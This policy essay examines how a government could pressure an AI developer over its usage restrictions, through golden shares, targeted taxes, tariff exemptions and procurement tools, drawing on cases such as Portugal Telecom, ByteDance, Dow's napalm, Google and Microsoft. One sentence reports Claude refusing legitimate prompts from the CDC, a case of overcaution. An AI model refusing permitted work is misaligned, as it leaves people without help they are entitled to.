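In 2010, the Portuguese government similarly blocked Portugal Telecom from selling its stake in Vivo, Brazil's largest mobile operator, to the Spanish company Telefónica for €7.15 billion. About 74% of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting on June 30 favored the sale, but the government vetoed it with its 500 special shares, out of almost 900 million shares in Portugal Telecom. It argued that a presence in Brazil was strategically important.

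The European Union's Court of Justice ruled on July 8 that those special shares were illegal, in a case the European Commission had brought two years earlier. Even so, Telefónica raised its offer to €7.5 billion, and Portugal Telecom agreed to sell on July 28, while arranging to buy into another Brazilian operator, Oi. The government had wanted the company to stay in Brazil, and it did. A veto that a court struck down within about a week still helped to change a deal worth billions. (Oi later went bankrupt, so Portugal Telecom's shareholders may not have been grateful.)

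The court based its ruling on the free movement of capital within the EU, reasoning that investors from other countries will be less willing to buy shares in a company if a government can overrule its owners. It accepted that security or the supply of essential services could justify a special power, but only if the power went no further than necessary and investors could tell in advance when the government might use it. Portugal's rules did not specify when officials could use the power, which left them almost unlimited discretion.

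Belgium won a similar case in 2002. Its government could oppose certain decisions about gas pipelines and other energy infrastructure, but it had to act within a short time and give reasons, and the companies could challenge its decisions in court. These limits made the Belgian power much harder to use as leverage on matters unrelated to energy.

Cooley and colleagues note that European governments used golden shares less after these rulings. The rulings do not bind the United States, where courts cannot review the president's finding that a foreign purchase threatens national security. Courts can still review the terms of an agreement, but the U.S. Steel share has no requirements comparable to Belgium's deadlines and written reasons.

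### China's one-percent stakes

Chinese "special management shares" are closer to an AI developer's problem because they concern what a technology company allows on its products. In April 2021, a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund linked to China's internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing unit. The unit held licenses for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao. The new shareholder appointed one of the unit's three directors, Wu Shugang, an official with a background in internet propaganda.

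The social network Weibo sold 1% of an operating unit to a similar investor in 2020. Weibo has told American shareholders that the investor can appoint one of the unit's three directors and veto certain matters related to content decisions.

The state has formal control over content, and at Weibo that control is part of the deal itself. There is little public evidence of how the directors have used it. No public record shows Wu ordering a particular post removed or an algorithm changed, and ByteDance has maintained that the stake does not affect TikTok's operations outside China.

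The Chinese government also got its way on content before it owned any of these shares. In 2018 regulators shut down Neihan Duanzi, a popular ByteDance joke app. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologized, and ByteDance promised to increase its team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000 people. Because regulators could already make ByteDance comply through the licensing system, it is hard to credit the 1% stake with the company's obedience. The board seat may still let officials learn of decisions earlier and object privately.

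### Two vetoes for an AI developer

A government that wanted a golden share in an AI lab could draft it in very different ways. Here are two invented versions.

- **The takeover veto:** "The company may not sell control to a foreign buyer, or move its headquarters or legal home abroad, without the government's written consent."
- **The supply veto:** "The company may not refuse, suspend or limit supply of its models to a federal agency for any lawful use without the government's written consent."

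The takeover veto covers a sale of the company to a foreign buyer or a move abroad, not usage restrictions. If Anthropic had been subject to it in February 2026, the company could still have refused Hegseth as it did.

The government could still trade its consent for a concession, as Britain did with BP. Suppose Alder, the invented lab that put the cost of complying at $600 million, wants a merger with a Canadian company that would be worth $1 billion to it. Officials tell Alder that approval would be easier if it lifted its restriction. Alder would gain $400 million by agreeing. If the merger were worth only $300 million, Alder would do better to give up the merger. If Alder never wanted a foreign deal, the veto would give officials nothing to trade.

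For an American lab, though, a takeover veto would add little to the president's existing powers. He can already block a foreign purchase on security grounds, and the government used that power as leverage to get its U.S. Steel share. A veto over relocation would add the most, but a lab whose customers and data centers are mostly in the United States seems unlikely to plan a move.

The supply veto covers usage restrictions because a restriction is a refusal to supply the model for certain uses. Unlike most vetoes, which stop a company from doing something, this one would stop it from refusing, so it would work much like an order that the company had accepted in advance. A large cash reserve would not help the lab, and its founders could not overrule the government on this subject even with 50.1% of the vote.

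Even the supply veto would override some restrictions more easily than others. It could void a contract term or a suspension of service, but a restriction trained into the model would remain until the lab retrained it, by agreement or under a court order. A lab could also argue that the veto imposed an unconstitutional condition, for example by forcing it to give up protected speech. The Harvard Law Review article argues that U.S. Steel's terms raise no such problem, but those terms concern plants and investment, and a court might treat an AI model differently.

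An actual supply veto would probably be worded more innocently. According to S&P Global, existing agreements on foreign investments have included promises to assure "continuity of supply" to the government. A lab that made this promise could keep its restrictions if the phrase meant supplying the same product on the same terms. But if officials could read it as covering any lawful use, the lab would have accepted the supply veto without noticing. Granite City suggests that the officials' reading would tend to prevail.

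There is no public sign that the US government has asked an AI developer for either veto. The closest proposals, such as Bernie Sanders's bill and OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake, concern ordinary ownership. According to the American Action Forum, Trump also mentioned possible "partnerships" with OpenAI and Anthropic in which the government would share the profits. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic and the White House were not discussing a government stake.

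The government would also need a way to get the share. Anthropic's founders could vote down a change to its charter, so officials would have to persuade them with an offer or a threat. A foreign investment could give officials the chance. Cooley and colleagues warn that nothing currently prevents the federal investment committee from demanding golden shares itself, without the president's involvement. A lab that offered a Gulf state fund a board seat might therefore expose itself to such a demand, which is another reason to sell such funds only passive shares.

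### Could a golden share protect a restriction?

A golden share might also help a lab keep its restrictions, because the takeover veto could stop a foreign buyer from acquiring the lab and dropping its safety rules. This would matter most at a lab where every share has one vote and a bidder could buy a majority. Anthropic's founders can already block a bidder as long as they agree, so the veto would be a backup for when their special share disappears.

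A government could go further and take a veto over any weakening of the lab's safety terms on an agreed list. If investors or a large commercial customer pressed the lab to drop its ban on helping to make biological weapons, its managers could truthfully reply that the decision was not theirs. That might be quite valuable to the lab, which would give up nothing as long as it meant to keep the ban anyway.

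The holder of a veto can always choose not to use it. In 2026 the customer pressing Anthropic to lift its restrictions was the US government, so if the government had held a golden share protecting those restrictions, it could have consented to lifting them. The share would have protected the restrictions only against other parties. Elections can also change what the holder wants, which is especially clear when a share names one president.

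Someone other than the customer could hold the veto. Congress could require its own approval before a lab weakened a listed restriction for the military. Or it could give the veto to an independent agency that had to publish its reasons and defend them in court, roughly on the Belgian model. Either process would be slower than a phone call from a cabinet secretary, and the delay would be partly intentional.

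Freezing safety terms would also make it harder to correct restrictions that turn out to be mistakes. When Claude refused legitimate prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Anthropic could work out a fix by itself. Under a broad freeze, it would have needed permission first. The list of frozen terms would therefore have to be short and limited to uses that the lab and the government both expect to keep opposing.

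## Taxes, levies and tax breaks

A government can take part of a company's profits without owning shares or holding a veto. The United States taxes corporate profits at a flat 21%, and Anthropic faces the same rate whether it sells Claude to the Pentagon or refuses. A general tax like this gives officials no benefit they can withhold from a company. Officials gain leverage when a tax falls on only a few companies, or when they can decide who has to pay.

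### Three ways to tax Birch

Birch, the hypothetical lab, ran out of cash sixteen months into its dispute with the government. In the worst case, it took in $600 million a year and owed $900 million. Suppose it also faces one of these measures.

| Measure | Yearly cost to Birch during the dispute | Who could spare Birch or single it out |
|---|---|---|
| A 21% tax on every company's profits | Nothing, because Birch is losing money | Congress, by writing a special rule |
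| A 5% levy on the revenue of four named AI companies | $30 million | Congress, by changing the list |
| An exemption from import duty | Nothing, or $60 million if Birch loses the exemption | The Commerce Secretary, by letter |

The profits tax doesn't hasten Birch's bankruptcy. It would even reduce a profitable lab's loss from refusing, since losing $100 million of profit would cut the lab's tax bill by $21 million.

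The levy takes a share of revenue even from a company that is losing money, so Birch runs out of cash about six weeks sooner. Members of Congress could offer to take Birch off the list, but that would require a new law, which no cabinet secretary could promise alone. With the exemption, the Commerce Secretary could make the threat and carry it out the next day.

Even under a general tax, the government might audit one company harder than its rivals. Federal law makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, their staff or almost any cabinet secretary to ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to audit a particular taxpayer. The ban doesn't cover the Attorney General, and a request that was only hinted at would be hard to prove, but few other kinds of government pressure carry a criminal penalty.

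### A cut of Nvidia's sales to China

In the spring of 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip in China. That August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*). Trump said he had first asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. Klaassen calls the administration's habit of making such demands "Government Usually Asks for a Cut", or GUAC.

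An official deciding on an ordinary export license has to judge whether the sale is dangerous, and the Treasury loses little if the official refuses. The 15% deal gave the government a financial reason to approve sales it could already block, since $10 billion of sales would bring in $1.5 billion. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Fortune (2025), warned that such deals could put national security at risk for the sake of revenue. A profits tax also gives the Treasury an interest in every profitable sale, but tax collectors cannot block the sale.

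An AI developer that paid for its export license would have a similar problem. Suppose Alder, the other invented lab, pays the US government 15% of its foreign revenue for permission to sell its model abroad. A foreign police force offers $200 million to use the model to track dissidents, and Alder declines because of its usage restrictions. The refusal costs the government $30 million, and the government can threaten the license Alder needs for all its other foreign sales. The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it can apply export controls to AI models, though there is no public report that it asked Anthropic for a share of its revenue.

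Lawyers objected to the 2025 deal mainly because the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, although it allows fees for services, and because a separate statute bars the Commerce Department from charging for export licenses. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) said both could be relevant, depending on the facts. Scissors thought 15% of revenue was plainly a tax, whatever officials called it. The government might have replied that chips made in Taiwan and shipped straight to China are not exports from any American state.

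Nobody had much reason to test these arguments in court. Nvidia and AMD were the obvious plaintiffs, but they wanted the licenses. A lab that accepted a similar bargain would also have little reason to sue.

The government found a legally safer way to charge for later chips by taxing them as imports, which the Constitution doesn't forbid. Trump said it would take 25% of sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains how this became an import duty in January 2026. The chips are made outside the United States, but the new licensing rules require independent testing inside it. Bringing them in for testing before they go to China triggers a 25% tariff. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the president's order ruled that out.

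Little money came in at first. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and a 25% duty on those sales would come to about $600 million. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chips. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Beijing had restricted imports, leaving about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong.

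### Tariff exemptions

The same tariff has an exemption that matters much more to AI developers. The White House's January proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, exempts chips bound for American data centers, startups, research and several other uses. The data-center exemption covers every company, so the Commerce Secretary could deny it to Amazon for hosting Anthropic only by changing the rule or disputing Amazon's paperwork. White & Case noted that the instructions don't explain how importers should prove what they will use the chips for, which leaves some room for such disputes. The proclamation also lets the Secretary exempt other uses that he thinks strengthen the American supply chain.

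Importers paid little or no tariff on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units they brought into the United States in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. A 25% duty on all of them would have cost about $36 billion. Ending the exemption would cost less than that unless the government also widened the tariff, which covers only chips within narrow performance bands. The Secretary was due to give the president a review of the data-center chip market by July 1, but Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, found that nothing had appeared by late August.

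Exemptions granted company by company would give officials far more leverage. In February, TrendForce relayed a Financial Times report that the Commerce Department planned to spare Amazon, Google and Microsoft from coming chip tariffs. The size of the relief would depend on how much the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC invested in the United States, and TSMC would pass exemptions on to its American customers. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was still promoting the principle that "if you build here, you don't pay", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026).

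The risk of political pressure depends heavily on how the government writes that rule. If it publishes a formula, such as a set number of duty-free chips for each new factory, a company that meets the formula has little to fear from an angry official. If Lutnick negotiates each company's relief himself, he could also ask why Amazon still rents computers to a lab that has refused the Pentagon. When companies applied for relief from Trump's first-term tariffs on Chinese goods, the finance professor Veljko Fotak and colleagues found that donors to Republicans were more likely to get it and donors to Democrats were less likely.

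### State tax breaks for data centers

About 38 to 40 states exempt data centers from sales tax on equipment such as servers, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*. The figures below come from Bloomberg Government, except Georgia's, which is a more recent estimate that AutoInformed took from a report by Good Jobs First, a group that wants to end these tax breaks.

| State | Revenue given up | Earlier figure |
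|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $2.5 billion (estimate for fiscal 2026) | About $330 million, before the state revised its estimate |
| Virginia | $1.6 billion (fiscal 2025) | About $100 million a year in early projections |
| Texas | More than $1 billion (fiscal 2025) | $130 million in the state's first estimate for that year |
| Illinois | $370 million | $10 million, early in the program |

When Texas created its data center tax exemption in 2013, it expected to lose at most $14 million over two years. It now projects losses of more than $3 billion for 2028 and 2029, according to *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits* (Gainey, 2026).

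The conditions concern investment and jobs, not what customers do with the computers. A standard Texas data center qualifies by spending at least $200 million and creating at least 20 well-paid jobs. If it falls short, the state comptroller can revoke the exemption and demand the unpaid tax with interest. The state had audited 20 of the 138 data centers that had qualified by July 2026, and found six out of compliance (Cobler, 2026, *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*). An official who wanted to punish one company could audit it, and might well find a violation.

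But that official would work for Texas, and the Pentagon has no power over the state's sales tax. The exemption also usually benefits whoever buys the equipment, often a cloud company, so losing it would affect a lab mainly through higher prices. State tax breaks would give more leverage to a governor whose own police wanted a usage restriction lifted.

Several states are now cutting these breaks, which could raise the cost of new data centers by more than 7%, according to *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026). In June Virginia kept its exemption but introduced the first statewide tax on data centers' electricity use (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). Such changes raise costs for the whole industry but don't give anyone leverage over a particular lab. *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (National Taxpayers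 Union, 2026) argues that the exemptions are not subsidies, because states normally exempt business equipment from sales tax. If so, they are closer to a general tax rule than to a favor, and states would have less excuse for withdrawing them from one company.

### Tax-exempt status

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it, a stake worth roughly $213 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation. If the Foundation lost its tax exemption and then sold its whole stake at that price, it could owe about $45 billion at the 21% corporate tax rate. Anthropic is less exposed to this risk because its Long-Term Benefit Trust has no right to a share of the profits.

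On April 14, 2025, Harvard University rejected the Trump administration's demands for changes to its governance, hiring and admissions, and the government froze about $2.2 billion in grants the same day. Trump suggested the next day that Harvard should lose its tax exemption, and in May he said the government would take it away. By the end of 2025, the IRS had not announced that it was revoking the exemption.

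The threats to Harvard's grants and to its tax exemption went so differently largely because of procedure. Agencies could stop paying grants immediately, and Harvard had to sue to get them back (a federal judge ruled for it in September). To revoke an exemption, the IRS has to examine the organization, explain its reasons and allow an internal appeal. The organization can then ask a court to decide. The ban on political requests for audits also applies, and Trump's public posts would have helped Harvard argue that any revocation was retaliation for its speech.

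These barriers are not absolute. In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court let the IRS deny a tax exemption to a university with racially discriminatory rules because those rules violated fundamental public policy. A government could argue that refusing to help the military does too, but that argument seems weak. The Court relied on decades of opposition to segregated education from all three branches of government, whereas Congress has never declared that companies must sell AI for every lawful use. The university also kept its exemption for years after the IRS changed its policy in 1970, so an official who tried this against a lab might wait a long time for it to give in.

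### The newspaper taxes

American courts have ruled on taxes that governments used against companies they disliked. In 1934 Louisiana, then dominated by Senator Huey Long, imposed a 2% tax on the advertising revenue of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. The tax applied to thirteen papers, nearly all of them critical of Long. The Supreme Court unanimously struck it down in *Grosjean v. American Press* (1936), finding that the state had used it to restrict the circulation of information.

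*Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) went further, striking down a tax without proof that the state meant to punish anyone. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publishers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a handful of publishers paid, and one company paid about two-thirds of the total. The Court reasoned that a legislature is accountable to all taxpayers when it taxes them alike, but if it can single out a few publishers, it can threaten them, and the threat alone may make them more cautious. Minnesota could still charge newspapers its ordinary sales tax.

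A lab would have a good case under *Grosjean* if Congress taxed it after it publicly criticized the Pentagon and lawmakers admitted that the criticism was the reason. Its case would be weaker against a tax on "any AI company that refuses a lawful federal use", because the government would argue that it was taxing a refusal to supply a product, not an opinion. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court let Congress withhold federal money from universities that kept military recruiters off campus, reasoning that the law regulated their conduct, not their speech. *Minneapolis Star* would help the lab only if judges treated an AI developer somewhat like a publisher. In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), the Court upheld a tax on cable television that newspapers and magazines did not have to pay, because it fell on many operators and did not threaten to suppress particular ideas.

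Winning may also take too long. The Minneapolis newspaper sued to recover taxes it had paid in 1974 and 1975, and didn't win until 1983. Unless a judge suspended the tax during the lawsuit, Birch would run out of cash long before a refund arrived.

### Taxes instead of shares

Taxation has drawbacks as a way to share the gains from AI. A company can be worth a trillion dollars before it reports much taxable profit, and it can move some of that profit abroad. The government's Intel shares gained more than $30 billion in under a year, which is more than any tax on Intel's profits could have raised. Founders who give their shares to charity may never pay tax on the increase in value.

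The public already receives 21% of AI companies' taxable profits through the corporate income tax, without holding any shareholder votes. Raising the rate by five points would bring in another 5% of pre-tax profits each year, whereas a 5% shareholder receives dividends only if the company decides to pay them. Sanders's one-time tax, payable in stock, would also share the gains, but it would transfer votes and board seats too. Officials would have much less reason to favor one lab over another if every lab paid the same tax rate than if the government owned shares in only some of them. A ten-point increase in the corporate tax rate in January 2026 might have raised Anthropic's tax bill, but it would not have given Hegseth any new way to threaten the company in February.

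## Dependence on government contracts and the record of defense contractors

Hegseth's department had a more direct way to hurt Anthropic, because it was one of the company's customers. Procurement dependence is the degree to which losing government contracts would hurt a company, either directly or because other customers leave too. Dow Chemical, Google and Microsoft all sold very little to governments, which would seem to be the safest position for a company that wants to keep a usage restriction, yet they made very different decisions about what to sell to armies.

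### Measuring dependence

The simplest measure of dependence is the government's share of revenue. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter, got 72% of its 2025 sales from the US government, including 63% from the Department of War, according to its *Form 10-K*. The F-35 alone accounted for 27% of sales. Most of its other customers are foreign governments, which buy through the US government or need its permission, so it could block many of those sales too.

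Microsoft is far more diversified than Lockheed Martin. It reports that no single customer provides more than a tenth of its revenue. Anthropic depended even less on the Pentagon. When Hegseth issued his ultimatum, its Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of its annualized revenue. Anthropic could replace that money within weeks. Lockheed Martin's *2025 Annual Report* lists $4.1 billion in cash at the end of 2025, which is about three weeks of sales.

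The government's direct share of revenue can understate a company's dependence on the government if other customers have to follow the government's rules. Alder, the invented lab, gets 15% of its revenue from the government and another 25% from contractors who might leave if Alder got into a dispute with the government.

How much of that 25% Alder would lose depends on whether contractors can keep its model out of their government work while still using it elsewhere. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in Anthropic's case, explains why this is hard with AI. Contractors use Claude to write and test software, and often can't tell afterwards which lines it wrote. A rule against using Claude to perform a military contract covers that work too, even if the contractor never sells Claude to the military. The trade associations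 supported Anthropic and had reason to stress the difficulty, but a cautious contractor might well find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere.

Access is harder to price. Some government work requires security clearances, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) puts the vetting for its Top Secret clearances at 18 months. If all of Alder's government work needed such clearances, and it lost them and had to repeat the vetting, it would forgo about $225 million of revenue even if every agency wanted it back the next day. A rival that already had clearances could take its place in the meantime.

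### What an ordinary government customer can do

Governments have several routine ways to deal with a supplier whose terms they dislike.

| Tool | What it requires | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating new terms | The supplier's agreement | One contract |
| Ending a contract for convenience | An official's decision that this is in the government's interest | All or part of one contract |
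| Declining to renew | Usually no stated reason | Future work under one contract |
| Finding a supplier not responsible | Doubts about its finances, abilities, record or integrity | One award at a time |
| Debarment | A listed cause such as fraud or serious failure to perform, plus notice and a chance to respond | New contracts with all federal agencies and many subcontracts, usually for up to three years |

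Negotiations between agencies and suppliers often start from the supplier's own terms. Since 1994, Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where they can, and TechNet points out that companies generally sell these products on commercial terms. A usage policy is one such term. The agency can ask for different terms, and either side can decline the deal.

An agency can also end a contract early. The standard clause for fixed-price work, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012), requires only that the contracting officer find termination to be "in the Government's interest". The supplier recovers its costs and a profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. If the government ended Alder's two-year, $300 million contract after one year, Alder would get nothing for the second year except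 some of the costs of winding down. Commercial contracts have different termination rules, but suppliers don't recover lost future profits under those either. A supplier can recover more by proving that officials acted in bad faith, which is very difficult.

Termination for default is harsher than termination for convenience, because the supplier may have to cover the extra cost of buying elsewhere. But it requires an actual or expected failure to perform, and a lab that insists on a restriction already in its contract hasn't failed to perform. The Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government's Convenience* explains that if the government terminates for default without good grounds, courts will typically treat it as a termination for convenience.

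Before awarding a contract, officials must also find that the supplier is "responsible", meaning honest and able to do the job. They can't use this requirement to blacklist a company quietly. In *Old Dominion Dairy v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), the D.C. Circuit ruled for a supplier whose integrity officials had questioned without giving it notice or a chance to respond.

Debarment reaches much further, so it comes with more protections. The rules forbid agencies to use it as punishment, and refusing the government's preferred terms is not one of the usual causes. (The government is rewriting its procurement rules, including those on termination, for which the SBA Office of Advocacy lists a proposed new version from June 2026.)

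The tools an agency can easily use against a lab whose restrictions it dislikes therefore affect only the agency's own purchases. They would have cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year under its main contract, and Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it did not object to the Department's using them. To reach Anthropic's other customers, Hegseth had to use two supply-chain statutes that Congress wrote with foreign saboteurs in mind.

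### Dow Chemical and napalm

Dow made napalm, a jellied gasoline for firebombs, for the US military from 1965 to 1969. The contract brought in about $5 million in 1966, less than 0.5% of Dow's sales, and about half that share the next year. All of Dow's government business made up less than 5% of its sales, so the company could easily have afforded to stop making napalm.

Dow's president, H. D. Doan, explained in *Dow Will Direct Its Efforts Toward a Better Tomorrow* (1967) why the company continued to supply the American military. Dow believed it should make what American soldiers needed in wartime if it could. The board had reconsidered when the protests began and decided to carry on. Doan rejected the comparison with German industrialists who had followed Hitler's orders, because he thought the American government still answered to the public. Dow did have a limit, though a very remote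 one, since Doan wrote that it would stop supporting the government if despots took over.

Doan saw no effect of the protests on sales, and more students were interviewing for jobs, though some shareholders had sold their stock. He worried more about the long run, because people were starting to think of a company with 800 products, including measles vaccine, as the one that made napalm.

Other manufacturers had also supplied napalm, but they dropped out until only Dow was left, according to International Business Times' *The Smell Of Napalm On 'Mad Men'*. They are better evidence than Dow that a diversified company can leave military work without much trouble. (In earlier wars the government had seized factories outright, but it had no need to do so while Dow was willing.)

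The Medical Committee for Human Rights, a civil rights group of health workers, tried to change Dow's policy as a shareholder after someone gave it five Dow shares. In March 1968 it asked the company to hold a shareholder vote on what was effectively a usage restriction, a rule that Dow would sell napalm only to buyers who gave reasonable assurance that nobody would use it on people. The following year the group proposed that Dow stop making napalm altogether.

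Dow refused to put the proposal on the ballot, arguing that choosing products was ordinary business for managers to handle and that the proposal was mainly political. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allowed Dow to leave it out, and the group went to court.

In *Medical Committee for Human Rights v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1970), Judge Tamm sent the matter back to the SEC. He noted that Dow's managers had said they made napalm "not because of business considerations, but in spite of them". He reasoned that managers need freedom to make day-to-day business decisions, but that this doesn't entitle them to use a company's resources for their own political or moral aims without letting shareholders object.

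That argument works just as well against a chief executive who turns down a profitable contract on principle. An investor in Anthropic could use it to demand a vote on dropping the company's military restrictions, though the founders would win if they voted together.

Dow gave in and held the vote in May 1971, and fewer than 3% of voting shareholders supported the proposal. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case as moot in an opinion by Justice Marshall, and the dismissal left Tamm's reasoning without legal force.

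By the time of the 1971 vote, Dow had not made napalm for two years. Its contract had expired in May 1969, but few people knew until TIME's *Dow Drops Napalm* and other reports appeared months later. Haan (2019), in *Civil Rights and Shareholder Activism*, thinks the protests and the shareholder campaign almost certainly influenced Dow, though the company never admitted it. Production stopped around the time of the first shareholder meeting that could have considered the proposal, which is suggestive but could be a coincidence. The vote is weak evidence of what shareholders would have wanted in 1968, because there was no longer any napalm production to stop.

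### Google from Maven to Gemini

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to analyze footage from military drones, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles ruling out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. Palantir took over the work, and Tom's Hardware reports that the program has since grown to $13 billion. Google's refusal probably cost it much more than the original contract was worth.

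Google gradually returned to military work. It won a place on the Pentagon's cloud contract in 2022. In February 2025 it deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance, and The Next Web quotes its explanation that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership." That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service powered by Google's Gemini chatbot.

In April 2026, Google agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for all lawful purposes, a source confirmed to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). The agreement says Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026) that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock,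 a researcher at LawAI, reads the contract as also requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. If he is right, Google has given up more control than OpenAI, which kept control of its safety software.

About 600 employees, and later roughly 1,000, signed a letter against the deal, but the letter failed. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff, and that after 2018 Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. A researcher at Google DeepMind said many colleagues didn't know about the contract.

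The Pentagon had also made refusing riskier. In 2018 Google risked losing a contract and perhaps some goodwill. By April 2026 Google had seen the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, while OpenAI and xAI accepted the terms and got the business. Nolan notes that Google could now argue that refusing would carry significant legal and business risks. Google depended little on the Pentagon directly in either year, but the Pentagon had shown it was willing to target a supplier's business with other customers.

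Google can still turn down military projects. It withdrew from a $100 million drone-swarm program, officially because it lacked resources. Internal records seen by Bloomberg and described by Tom's Hardware show that Google withdrew after an ethics review. Google may have found it easier to decline one project quietly than to defend a general rule in public.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

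In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft (2025) responded that its standard terms prohibited such use and hired a law firm to investigate. In September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had turned off certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry.

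Microsoft cut only the subscriptions connected with the alleged surveillance and kept selling to the Israeli military. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and Amnesty International noted that it still supplied the defense ministry with other products, including for military purposes.

The refusal may not have changed much for Unit 8200. According to reporting collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit seems to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of The Guardian's article, well before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud.

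Microsoft also had trouble telling whether anyone had broken its rules. Its privacy commitments kept investigators from opening the customer's files, so they reviewed Microsoft's own accounts, emails and other business records. Smith thanked The Guardian for finding sources that Microsoft could not reach. Without journalists or a whistleblower, Microsoft might not have enforced the restriction.

Microsoft has been more accommodating to the Pentagon than to Israel. Nolan lists it among the companies that accepted terms similar to Google's "any lawful purpose". One possible explanation is that the US government can at least try to bring an antitrust case against Microsoft in the United States or tell American defense contractors to stop using its software, and Israel can't do either. Microsoft may also trust American law more, or prefer to act only when it has evidence of a particular abuse.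 Its decisions are consistent with all three explanations.

### Revenue, ownership and staff

The government's share of revenue was small in every case, so it can't explain why these companies decided differently. Dow kept supplying napalm, Google left Maven and later signed a broader contract, and Microsoft cut off part of one customer's service. A company with little government business can refuse without losing much revenue, but it will only do so if its leaders want to.

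Ownership doesn't explain much, since Google changed course while the same two founders controlled it. Dow's executives answered to ordinary shareholders who could have voted them out, but very few of those shareholders voted for the napalm proposal. In both cases, voting rights left these leaders room to follow their own judgment.

Employee opposition best explains Google's decision in 2018. It may also have helped at Microsoft, where staff had protested for months over the company's work for Israel, but The Guardian's evidence emerged at the same time. At Dow, most of the pressure came from students, clergy and doctors outside the company. Staff can also object to a deal and lose, as they did with Google's 2026 contract, especially if management can replace them or believes it soon will be able to.

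These cases are also unusual because they caused public fights, which is why people remember them. A company that quietly declines to bid on a military contract leaves almost no record, and hardly anyone remembers which manufacturers gave up napalm before Dow did. Including these quiet refusals would probably make low dependence on government contracts look more useful to a company that wants to refuse.

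None of the three companies was a defense specialist like Lockheed, so their examples don't show how hard it is for a highly dependent supplier to refuse. Refusing is presumably very hard, but such a company also tends to attract managers and engineers who are happy to make weapons. If it never refused anything, it would be hard to tell whether the company was afraid to refuse or just had no objection.

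### SpaceX and the supplier nobody could replace

In June 2025 Trump threatened to end the government's contracts with Elon Musk's companies after they fell out, initially over a budget bill (Scientific American's *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs*). SpaceX had roughly $22 billion in federal contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the spacecraft NASA relied on to take astronauts to the International Space Station, but he soon backed down. *Trump Threat to Pull Musk Contracts Imperils US Space Ambitions* (Grush, McBride and Pashankar, 2025) described how much NASA and the military stood to lose.

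On June 9 an official at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, asked agencies to fill in a "scorecard" for their SpaceX contracts. Agencies had to list each contract's value and whether a competitor could do the work, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), which cites a Wall Street Journal report. Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reports that officials concluded the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of the contracts.

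The government's leverage over a supplier depends partly on what the government would lose by carrying out a threat against that supplier. Lockheed relies on the government for nearly three-quarters of its sales, but the government wants 2,456 F-35s and can't buy them from anyone else. That gives Lockheed some bargaining power over prices and deadlines, but not over where the Air Force flies the planes.

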